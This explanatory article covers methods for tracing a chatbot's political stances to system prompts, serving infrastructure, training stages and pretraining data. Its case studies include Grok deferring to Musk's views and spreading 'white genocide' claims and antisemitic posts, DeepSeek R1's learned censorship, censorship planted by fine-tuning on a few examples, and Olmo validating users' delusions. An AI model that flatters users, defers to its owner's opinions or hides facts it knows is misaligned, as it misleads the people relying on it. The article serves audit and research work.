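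Neumann and colleagues attribute these differences to where the information appeared, but the wording also differed. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only a statement like "I am a nationalist." That instruction could easily explain the partisan tone. Testing the effect of position alone would require the same sentences in both places. Still, the study shows that two sentences users never see can change how a model describes political groups.

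### Grok and "white genocide", February to May 2025

The best-known disputes about system prompts concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X and in its own app. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation, and its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added the instruction and said that xAI had removed it (Czopek, 2025). There is good evidence that the instruction existed, since the company's admission matches the model's output.

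But removing the line doesn't seem to have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok was still less critical of Musk and Trump in tests that April. The article suggests that xAI may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its outputs. A routine model update or different search results could also explain the difference.

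On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as ones about a baseball player's salary or a photo of a dog. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the earlier version and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

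Outsiders could verify Grok's replies, but they have only xAI's word for the cause. CNBC reproduced the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and they soon stopped. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* describes the published prompts as essentially technical, with no sign of political influence. They would look like that whether xAI had restored the old text or the cause had never been in the prompt. As Kröger and Barkett note, xAI did not release the altered version, so nobody outside the company can run the removal test.

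Some circumstantial evidence supports xAI's account. A standing instruction applies to every reply, which would explain why the subject came up in conversations about baseball. A slant learned from training data would more likely appear when someone asked about South Africa. The behavior also started and stopped suddenly, which suggests a prompt edit, although a company can replace a model's weights just as suddenly.

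### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In an article two days later, Czopek attributed the posts to the new instruction, which was a reasonable suspicion given the public evidence.

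xAI then gave a different explanation. As Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports, the company said that a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had inserted a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said that it had run ablations and found three lines responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They directed Grok to:

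- tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct"
- reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering
- reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging

The timing fits the public record. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific is 6 p.m. Eastern the next day, roughly when Grok began to disown its earlier posts, by Czopek's account. But xAI published no rates or test questions, so outsiders have to trust its claim about which lines mattered.

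Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the first of the three lines had never appeared in xAI's published prompts. Anyone who tested the published prompt line by line would have missed it, and might have wrongly ruled out the prompt as the cause or blamed the line about politically incorrect claims.

Outsiders could still test part of xAI's explanation by giving a Grok model the three lines through the API. They would have to include hostile posts in the conversation, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread should do little harm in a polite one. They could also try the same lines on other companies' models. If those models became only rude, Grok's training would probably be part of the explanation too, although xAI said the cause was independent of Grok's underlying language model.

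### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and this time outsiders could observe much more. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. The visible search log showed that Grok looked for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". Other users saw similar searches, although in one reported run Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) adds a useful control: a question about the best type of mango led to no search for Musk's opinion.

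Neither the system prompt Willison obtained nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran broader searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. This was a single run, but it suggests that Grok searched for Musk's views because it was asked for its own opinion. Willison guessed that the model had learned that Musk owns xAI and treated his views as a guide to its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15.

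Even so, the prompt may have contributed. It included a statement that the model was Grok 4, built by xAI, and an instruction to run searches that represent all parties on controversial questions. Deleting either one might have made the model search for Musk's posts less often. A prompt can cause a behavior without containing an instruction to do it, so reading the prompt isn't enough to rule it out as a cause.

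xAI responded by adding a line, which Willison (2025) quotes, saying that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. A comment in the prompt also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder. xAI evidently thought that the weights were at least part of the cause. A line can suppress a habit that the model learned in training, so even a successful correction to the prompt doesn't show that the prompt was at fault.

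### What published prompts leave out

Anthropic has published the system prompts of Claude's web and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs the changes. The company doesn't apply these prompts to its API, so an investigator can easily run a removal test by sending the same API request with the published prompt and with no system prompt, then comparing the responses.

The published prompt is incomplete, however. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared it with a leaked copy and found that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The search instructions alone came to 6,471 tokens and covered when and how often to search and how much to quote. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) reports that by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had 23 tools in the app, and that their descriptions were still missing from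 the published prompt.

These omissions matter for political questions because search instructions help determine whether an answer comes from the weights or from today's news. A reconstruction based only on the published text could differ from the real app on current disputes, even with the same weights. The published text can also affect measurements. The prompt for Opus 4.7 allows Claude to decline to give one-word answers on contested issues, so a yes-or-no questionnaire may get more refusals in the app than through the API.

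The published text may also be out of date. In July 2025, Willison described xAI's process for updating its public prompts as manual and inadequate. As of September 2026, xAI had not updated the prompt files on its GitHub account, now called SpaceXAI, since November 18, 2025. It probably changed at least one of the prompts it was using in those ten months.

Software that people run on their own computers avoids this problem. When xAI released the source code of its coding tool, Grok Build, in 2026, Willison found the main system prompt in one of the files. A user can edit that file, run the tool again, and know exactly which text changed.

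### Leaked prompts as evidence

When a company doesn't publish its prompts, investigators often turn to leaks, which users obtain from the chatbot's own output. Collections such as *System Prompts Leaks* contain purported prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.2. Language models are good at copying text from their context, so a leak can be accurate word for word, but they are also good at inventing plausible prompts.

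The usual check is to compare copies of the prompt that different people obtained in separate conversations. If long passages match exactly, the model probably didn't make them up, because it would be unlikely to invent the same wording every time. But matching copies may have a common source other than the live prompt. Willison raised the possibility that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, had searched online and returned the ordinary Grok 4 prompt instead of its own. A model could also recite an older prompt from its training data.

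Comparing a leaked prompt with official text provides stronger evidence. One leaked Grok 4 prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), contains an instruction about the model's identity that matches the wording in xAI's public files. The leaked version lacks the words "even when asked", which xAI later added to that instruction, so it appears to be an earlier version. The match makes the whole leak more credible, but it doesn't directly verify the leak's section on tools.

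An investigator can also check whether a leaked prompt predicts the app's behavior. Kröger and Barkett use a test that Levin and colleagues designed to determine whether a service runs a known prompt. To apply it to a leaked prompt, the investigator would compare the app's answers with the API's answers under that prompt. A clear difference means that something is missing or wrong, though not necessarily in the prompt. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the questions may not involve the parts that differ.

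Even a genuine leak may be incomplete. Neumann and colleagues describe how developers and operators each add their own layer of instructions, often without seeing the others', and a leak may contain just one layer. A leak also shows the prompt only as it was at one time. For example, a perfect copy of Grok's prompt from May 13, 2025 would contain nothing about South Africa.

### A model's account of its own instructions

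Many people ask a chatbot why it said something, but in May 2025 Grok gave contradictory answers. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote "white genocide", it said no. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok claimed to other users that it had instructions to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real". The second answer fits xAI's later statement better, but Grok may have been quoting its prompt, agreeing with a user's accusation, or repeating what people were already writing on X.

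Investigators can compare a model's recitation of its prompt with other copies. Explaining a behavior is a different task because it requires a claim about cause and effect, which the model can get wrong even with the whole prompt in its context.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for a trustworthy self-report. The report must match the model's behavior, and the same internal process must produce both. Researchers trained models to act on certain preferences and asked about those preferences in separate conversations. Accurate reports emerged much later in training than the behavior, so a model can act on a preference well before it can describe it accurately.

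*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations by adding a single word to a question, for instance changing "Jordan stayed late at the office" to "Jordan secretly stayed late at the office". If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the added word. The same test works for a system prompt. If the retailers' chatbot opposes the tax only when the shopkeeper line is present but explains its view purely in terms of economics, the explanation is unfaithful. But by then the investigator has found the cause by changing the prompt and no longer needs the explanation.

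Explanations also vary from run to run, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for one may change the decision being explained. Training may help, since *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own behavior kept track of changes in it that their training examples didn't cover. But someone using a commercial chatbot can't easily tell whether its self-reports are that good. They are best treated as a source of hypotheses about which line in the system prompt is responsible, which can then be tested by looking for that line or removing it.

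xAI posted its July explanation from the same X account that publishes Grok's replies, so readers can mistake a generated reply for a company statement. Engadget reported that a later reply from that account to a user included the words "we fixed a bug". Because Grok generated that reply, it is no evidence of what xAI's engineers did.

### Mistaking a prohibition for a cause

Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, which usually mean that somebody once did the thing they forbid. *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (Breunig, 2025) describes how Anthropic seems to notice unwanted behaviors and then address them in the prompt. For example, the Claude 4 prompt told the model never to begin by calling a question great or fascinating, most likely because Claude had picked up a habit of flattery in training. Someone who noticed the flattery and then found it mentioned in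 the prompt might blame the line that was meant to stop it. Readers could make the same mistake about a line in the prompt of OpenAI's coding tool Codex that forbids talk of goblins.

The removal test can show whether a line in the prompt is suppressing a behavior or causing it. Suppose a chatbot's prompt says "Do not lecture people about sugar", yet it lectures them in 10 answers out of 100. If deleting the line raises the count to 40, the line was suppressing a habit that comes from somewhere else. If the count falls to 2, the line was causing most of the lectures. The second result is possible because models tend to bring up whatever their prompt mentions. The Claude 4 prompt contained a note about the 2024 US election and an instruction not to mention that information unless it was relevant.

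A line removed from a prompt is also informative. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but the one for Opus 4.7 did not. Willison presumes that the newer model no longer overused them. Anyone with API access to both models could check by running them without a system prompt and counting how often each uses those words.

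## Comparing the hosted service, the downloaded weights and earlier training stages

If a behavior persists without the system prompt, it may come from the weights or from other software the company runs around them, such as a filter on questions and answers. If the weights are downloadable, an investigator can ask the company's app, its API and a local copy of the model the same questions and see where the behavior stops. If the developer has also released earlier checkpoints, the investigator can test those too and find the training stage at which the behavior began.

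### What each copy of the model can rule out

Suppose a chatbot opposes the drinks tax in 80 of 100 answers in its developer's app. The weights are public, so an investigator repeats the questions through the API and on a local copy. Each number is how many of 100 answers oppose the tax.

| App | API | Local copy | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 30 | The app's system prompt, search tool or filters |
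| 80 | 80 | 30 | A filter or hidden instruction on the API, or different weights |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | The weights |

The hosted and downloaded copies have to match in everything except the service. They need the same model version, numerical precision, temperature and chat template, which is the file that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Some software for running models locally inserts a default system prompt, which the investigator has to remove.

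Filters often leave traces. A language model can only produce text, so an error code in place of an answer must come from the server. According to Lin, filters in DeepSeek's official app interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But the weights of DeepSeek's R1 are public, and people who ran the model without the app also got refusals.

### DeepSeek R1 without DeepSeek's servers

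R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied local censorship, their term for when one model refuses or evades questions that comparable models answer.

An existing set of prompts on Chinese political topics was unsuitable because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of it. Many of those prompts asked for something harmful, so refusing them had nothing to do with China. The researchers built their own set. They drew 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, and collected questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They removed every question that any of three reference models flagged as unsafe, then kept those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 questions in English.

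R1 skipped its reasoning in all of these cases, giving a stock answer favorable to China in 97.3% of them and refusing in the other 2.7%.

This set contains only questions that R1 censors, so it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90% on 86 topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

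R1 showed no censorship when asked to summarize or translate articles on the same subjects. A keyword filter would probably have blocked those requests too, so R1 seems to have learned to censor its answers to direct questions.

The researchers also gave the 10,030 questions to other models:

| Model | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's general-purpose model | 1,344 (13.4%) |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
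| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 13 clear refusals (0.13%) |

QwQ-32B shows the clearest difference between the service and the weights. It almost never refused when the researchers ran it locally, but they found its official web chat much stricter. They give no figures for the web chat, so the size of the gap is unknown. The count of 13 also includes only clear refusals, so it would exclude a fluent answer that repeats the government's position.

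### Error messages and omissions on the DeepSeek API

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) audited the hosted version of R1. In February and March 2025, they sent 646 sensitive topics in Chinese to DeepSeek's API, asking it to comment on each as a social issue.

Twelve topics produced no answer. For four of them, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", which can only come from a filter. For the other eight, it returned a blank response, which may also come from a filter but could be an ordinary server fault.

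For the remaining topics, the researchers compared R1's visible reasoning with its final answer:

relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

The score was 0 for 72 topics, or about 11%, meaning that R1 mentioned the topic while reasoning and then gave an answer that contained none of the topic's words. Some of these answers may still have discussed the topic, since an answer about VPNs that called them only "circumvention tools" would also score 0. None of the 20 neutral control topics scored 0, but in a group that small, this would happen about one time in ten even if neutral topics had the same 11% rate.

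The API audit alone can't show that these omissions come from the weights, because a provider could also use hidden instructions or rewrite an answer before sending it. Running the same 646 prompts on a local copy of the model would help identify the source. *R1dacted* can't replace that test, because it used different questions, a different main language and different settings.

Qiu and colleagues found far less outright refusal than *R1dacted* did, and suggest that the earlier study tested distilled models with stricter moderation. That explanation is wrong, because the distilled models in *R1dacted* censored almost nothing and its high rates are for R1 itself. A more likely reason for the difference is that *R1dacted* kept only questions that R1 had already censored.

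### Why a local test doesn't identify the data

R1 censors its answers even when it runs on computers that DeepSeek doesn't control, so DeepSeek's servers can't be the whole cause. Changing the weights also changes the behavior. Lin describes how independent groups fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the suppressed questions, which reduced its political refusals.

This evidence doesn't show how the behavior entered the weights. The model may have learned it during pretraining from Chinese websites, where censors had already removed much of the critical material. DeepSeek may also have included stock answers in its fine-tuning data, or rewarded such answers in reinforcement learning. Any of these would produce a model that behaves in much the same way.

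The pattern of an empty reasoning section followed by a patriotic paragraph probably comes from fine-tuning, since web pages don't contain it. R1 and V3 also started from the same pretrained model, and V3 censored only 13.4% of the questions, which again suggests that much of R1's behavior came after pretraining. The true gap between the two models is probably smaller, because the question set leaves out any question that V3 censors and R1 answers.

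Naseh and colleagues also tested how much data it takes to train a model to censor in this way. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples, plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 censored answers added, the model censored its responses to 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 191 of 200 (95.5%), and some of the censorship spread to other Chinese topics. Thirty examples are about 3% of that dataset, too few to notice in a published summary of training data. The experiment shows that fine-tuning could have produced R1's behavior, but not that DeepSeek did it this way.

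The distilled models, by contrast, hardly censor at all. DeepSeek made them by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, probably very few of which contained censored answers. A model can learn to reason like another model without learning its political censorship if the training examples don't show it.

### Newer Chinese models

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) examined two open-weight Qwen3 models. They chose 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, favoring ones the larger model tended to answer wrongly. The models often stated falsehoods but occasionally answered the same question correctly, and counting refusals would have missed most of this behavior.

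The researchers conclude that the models know the facts and learned to suppress them. The occasional correct answers show that the facts are in the weights. But a model pretrained on both state media and foreign newspapers might give a mixture of true and false answers even if nobody had trained it to hide anything.

In July 2026, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts promoting claims. Fifty were uncontroversial, and another 50 were factually grounded but critical of China. Each claim came in four framings. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a model wrote a post without weakening the claim.

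| Model | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 | 78 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 88 | 24 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 | 55 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99 | 92 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70 | 83 | −14 |

OpenAI's models dropped by 12 to 18 points, so a modest drop may only reflect caution about accusations in general. The drops for DeepSeek and Kimi are much too large to be explained by such caution. GLM 5.2, which also has a Chinese developer, barely changed, so a developer's nationality is a poor predictor of its model's behavior.

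Kimi's result has at least two causes. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 requests critical of China with an error code, and the researchers counted these as refusals. Kimi complied with about 48 of the 200. Even if it had complied with all 55 blocked requests, the total would be about 103, or 52%, still far below 88%, so something other than the visible blocks must account for the rest of the gap. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of training from those of filtering, because they reached every model through an online service. Running a model locally could separate them if its weights are public.

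Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture in Alibaba's Qwen3 Max. The API returned errors for several questions about Taiwan, including "Is Taiwan a country?", while other answers called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. The errors came from the service, but the source of the answers is unclear because Ko used only cloud services.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, suggests that DeepSeek deliberately trained a model to spread propaganda abroad. That model passed five of ten questions in Chinese and one in English. The results differ on four questions, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a reliable difference between languages would not show that DeepSeek intended it.

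Other results point in the opposite direction. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Anyone comparing a hosted model in Chinese with a local copy in English could mistake the effect of language for the effect of a filter.

### Comparing checkpoints from one training run

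Once a behavior has turned up in the weights, earlier checkpoints can narrow down when it got there. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, define the change in a stance on topic T between checkpoints t and t′ as:

M = v(t′, T) − v(t, T)

Here v is the average probability that an answer supports the topic. The researchers calculate the same quantity for neutral and opposing answers. Suppose the drinks-tax model opposes the tax in 35% of answers as a base model, 40% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 80% after RL. The largest change is 38 points, at DPO, so that stage is the most likely cause of the model's opposition.

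Comparing a model's checkpoints before and after DPO gives better evidence of what DPO did than comparing two finished products, because the checkpoints differ only in the DPO training. But the comparison doesn't show that DPO would have had this effect on any model. DPO may have amplified a weak tendency from pretraining, and the same answer pairs might have done nothing to a model without that tendency. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened if the developer had used DPO without SFT.

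### How Olmo 3's values changed

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels applied this method to the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, compares five checkpoints: the base model and the model after each of four training stages, which are SFT on worked reasoning, SFT on ordinary instructions, DPO and RL.

The test has 43,960 queries that each bring two of 265 values into conflict without naming them. The values include "trauma responsiveness", "goal orientation" and "luxury". For each query, Claude Opus 4 had written 14 sample responses, ranging from strongly opposing each value to strongly favoring it. A judge model compared Olmo's answer with these samples and gave each value a position from 0 to 6. The value with the higher position counted as the winner for that query.

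The researchers turned the wins into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players. Each value i gets a score s(i), and the probability that it beats value j is:

P(i beats j) = e^s(i) / (e^s(i) + e^s(j))

A value that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the matches between them. Only differences between scores matter, so a value can fall in the ranking because others gained, even if the model expresses it as strongly as before.

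The ranking changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during SFT on reasoning and least during RL. Values related to safety, such as "age and developmental appropriateness", rose during instruction SFT, which included data designed to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, then fell during DPO. The researchers suspect that RL changed little because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

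Olmo 3 also began to validate the delusions of users with psychosis, an extreme form of sycophancy, at the DPO stage. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, found that the earlier OLMo 2 began to comply with harmful requests at the same stage.

To test the DPO data directly, the researchers trained the SFT model on a smaller set of the pairs, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Values associated with refusal rose after the swap. This is stronger evidence than the checkpoint comparison, because the two runs differed only in which answer was preferred.

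Someone reading the pairs would not always have predicted the outcome. In another dataset, HH-Harmless, the chosen answer is safer than the rejected one, yet the model became less safe after training on that dataset. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than the ones the model already gave.

Sun and colleagues used the activations from the chosen and rejected answers to predict much of the change during DPO without training a model. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741. The longer account tests more models and calls the results "somewhat inconclusive". The researchers suspect that their approximations were too simple, and they also found that many values rise and fall together.

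### How refusals distorted the ranking

Many values move together because refusals score highly on the test. For example, when a user asks for the full text of a new novel, the sample response that most strongly favors "intellectual property rights" is a refusal. If SFT makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, this value will rise, along with every other value whose best sample response is a refusal. The ranking would then show dozens of changed values, even though the model had only become more likely to refuse.

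To measure the problem, the researchers scored each value by the share of its most favorable sample responses that were refusals, then compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading models. Claude models showed a strong positive correlation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 showed strong negative ones. Much of the apparent difference in character between these models may be a difference in how often they refuse.

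The researchers then generated new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with sample responses that contained no refusals. The new results still correlated somewhat with the old refusal scores. The researchers interpret this as a real connection between values, since a model that favors one safety-related value tends to favor others. The new test therefore reduces the distortion but doesn't establish exactly how much of the original change was due to refusal.

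The same problem can affect measurements of a political stance, so evaluators should count refusals separately at every checkpoint. A model that starts declining questions about the drinks tax after SFT will oppose the tax less often, even if its view hasn't changed.

### The same stage can have different effects

The Olmo 3 result doesn't mean that DPO generally reshapes a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints while training Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

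SFT had large effects early in training. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. DPO on a standard preference dataset had smaller effects, raising support for immigration by 0.02 and opposition by 0.10.

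The researchers attribute this to the chosen and rejected answers usually expressing similar values. When they built pairs whose answers disagreed sharply, preference optimization did change the model's stances. An investigator who suspects that DPO changed a model's stance on a subject should therefore check whether the two answers in each pair differ on that subject.

### Base models don't answer like assistants

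The earliest checkpoints are the hardest to test. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" after each question to encourage an answer, so the base model and its successors may receive slightly different prompts.

Multiple-choice questions don't reliably measure a base model's political leanings. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base picked the same answer option on about 95 to 100% of questions before any further training. Its apparent stance would depend on which answer the researcher had put in that position. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then removed this bias, the measured rate of a given stance could jump without any change in the model's political leanings.

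*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to two versions of a sentence, one with a stereotype and one with its opposite, instead of asking the model for answers. This method works at every stage, and the paper applied it to several hundred checkpoints. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. The overall level then changed little through midtraining, SFT, DPO and RL.

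However, comparing sentence probabilities and testing answers measure different things. A finished assistant may still assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence but never write it in reply to a user. Someone who wants to explain what a chatbot tells people also needs to test its answers, even if the early checkpoints answer poorly.

### A stage's name can hide the source

A sharp change in a stance between the base model and the SFT checkpoint suggests that the SFT data caused the change. A stance already present in the base model may come from ordinary web text or from midtraining, which in Olmo 3 included instructions and worked reasoning. Testing a checkpoint from the end of pretraining would show whether the stance was there before midtraining.

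Training on another model's output can also obscure who chose a behavior. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made their models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. A checkpoint comparison would correctly trace the neutrality to SFT. But the choice to make a chatbot neutral would have been OpenAI's, and the people who ran the SFT may not have known they were copying it.

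### Missing checkpoints

Most open-weight developers release too few checkpoints for a full comparison. They usually release one base model and one finished model, as the list in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shows for families such as Kimi K2 and Qwen3. With these two checkpoints, an investigator can separate the effects of the base model's training from those of everything that followed, but can't tell the effects of SFT from those of DPO or RL. For some finished models on the list, the developers have not released the base weights, so an investigator can't compare stages.

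Fully open releases allow experiments as well as comparisons. In an article published by Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen explains that his team could change one component of the training pipeline and measure the result against the official checkpoints.

Only the developer of a closed model can compare it with its earlier training stages. Google DeepMind took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT with Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the models it sells. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that these models behaved very similarly to the ones it sells on tests of harmful answers, excessive refusals and cheating on programming tasks. Later stages such as RL therefore seem to have added little to these behaviors. The evidence doesn't fully support the title, because the post gives no results for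 the models before SFT. Without those results, readers can't tell how much came from SFT and how much from pretraining.

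## Searching the pretraining data for the source of a stance

If the earliest checkpoint's answers already favor one side, the next step is to examine the text it learned from. For the few models with open corpora, an investigator can search that text for particular phrases, or draw a random sample and count how many documents favor each side.

### Finding a phrase in trillions of words

Suppose a base model opposes the drinks tax and keeps calling it "a burden on the corner shop". Scanning terabytes of text for that phrase is slow, so search tools index the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of the phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool then counts the occurrences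 or returns the documents that contain them.

A suffix array takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index that is 44% of the size of the text. The index covers 46 terabytes of text, including three releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Anyone can search it through a web page, and counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

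Exact search misses rewordings. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) represents each word as a vector and looks for sequences of similar words. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals", for example, have a similarity score of about 0.62, where 1 means identical. The number of possible variants grows exponentially with the length of the phrase, so the program builds them up one word at a time and drops any that don't occur in the corpus. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. But words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors, so a search for "support the tax" may also return "oppose the tax".

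A phrase count is a poor measure of opinion. If 900 documents contain "a burden on the corner shop", some may quote the phrase to refute it.

### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to training text

OLMoTrace, a tool on Ai2's website, starts from a model's whole answer. For one version of OLMo 2, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, including the fine-tuning data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

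1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and can't be made longer without losing the match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words. The tool keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer.
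3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and the answer.

An average answer of 458 tokens yields 23 stretches of text and takes about 4.5 seconds to process. GPT-4o judged 63% of the top-ranked documents to be relevant to the conversation.

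Because the second step keeps a fixed proportion of each answer, the tool highlights something in almost every answer, even when the wording is ordinary. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a short biography of himself, and it wrongly wrote that he had co-founded one AI company and worked at another. OLMoTrace matched the words "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a different man. None of the documents Willison saw were related to him, so they couldn't explain the errors.

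### Why a match doesn't establish a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer. A match shows only that the wording was in the training data. If 500 other pages make the same complaint about the drinks tax, removing the matching page would not change the answer.

As a control, an investigator can trace an answer that takes the opposite side. If an answer in favor of the tax matches just as many training documents, the matches can't explain why the model usually opposes the tax.

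Finding no match is weak evidence too. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed variables in copied code, and OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer passages. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many documents share. Opinions are even easier to reword than code, and a model can learn one from articles without repeating any of their sentences.

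Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer, which comes closer to identifying what caused it. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that uses them to trace social reasoning, but influence functions require too much compute to run over trillions of tokens.

### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

A random sample can show the balance of views in a corpus, including views that share no wording with the model's answers. The most thorough attempt is the 2026 revision of the study by Ceron and colleagues, whose method for measuring a model's stance appeared earlier. They chose three models whose training data don't overlap: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, then had two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning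 or neutral.

| Dataset | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 SFT | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 DPO | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 pretraining (RefinedWeb) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
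| Pythia pretraining (the Pile) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |

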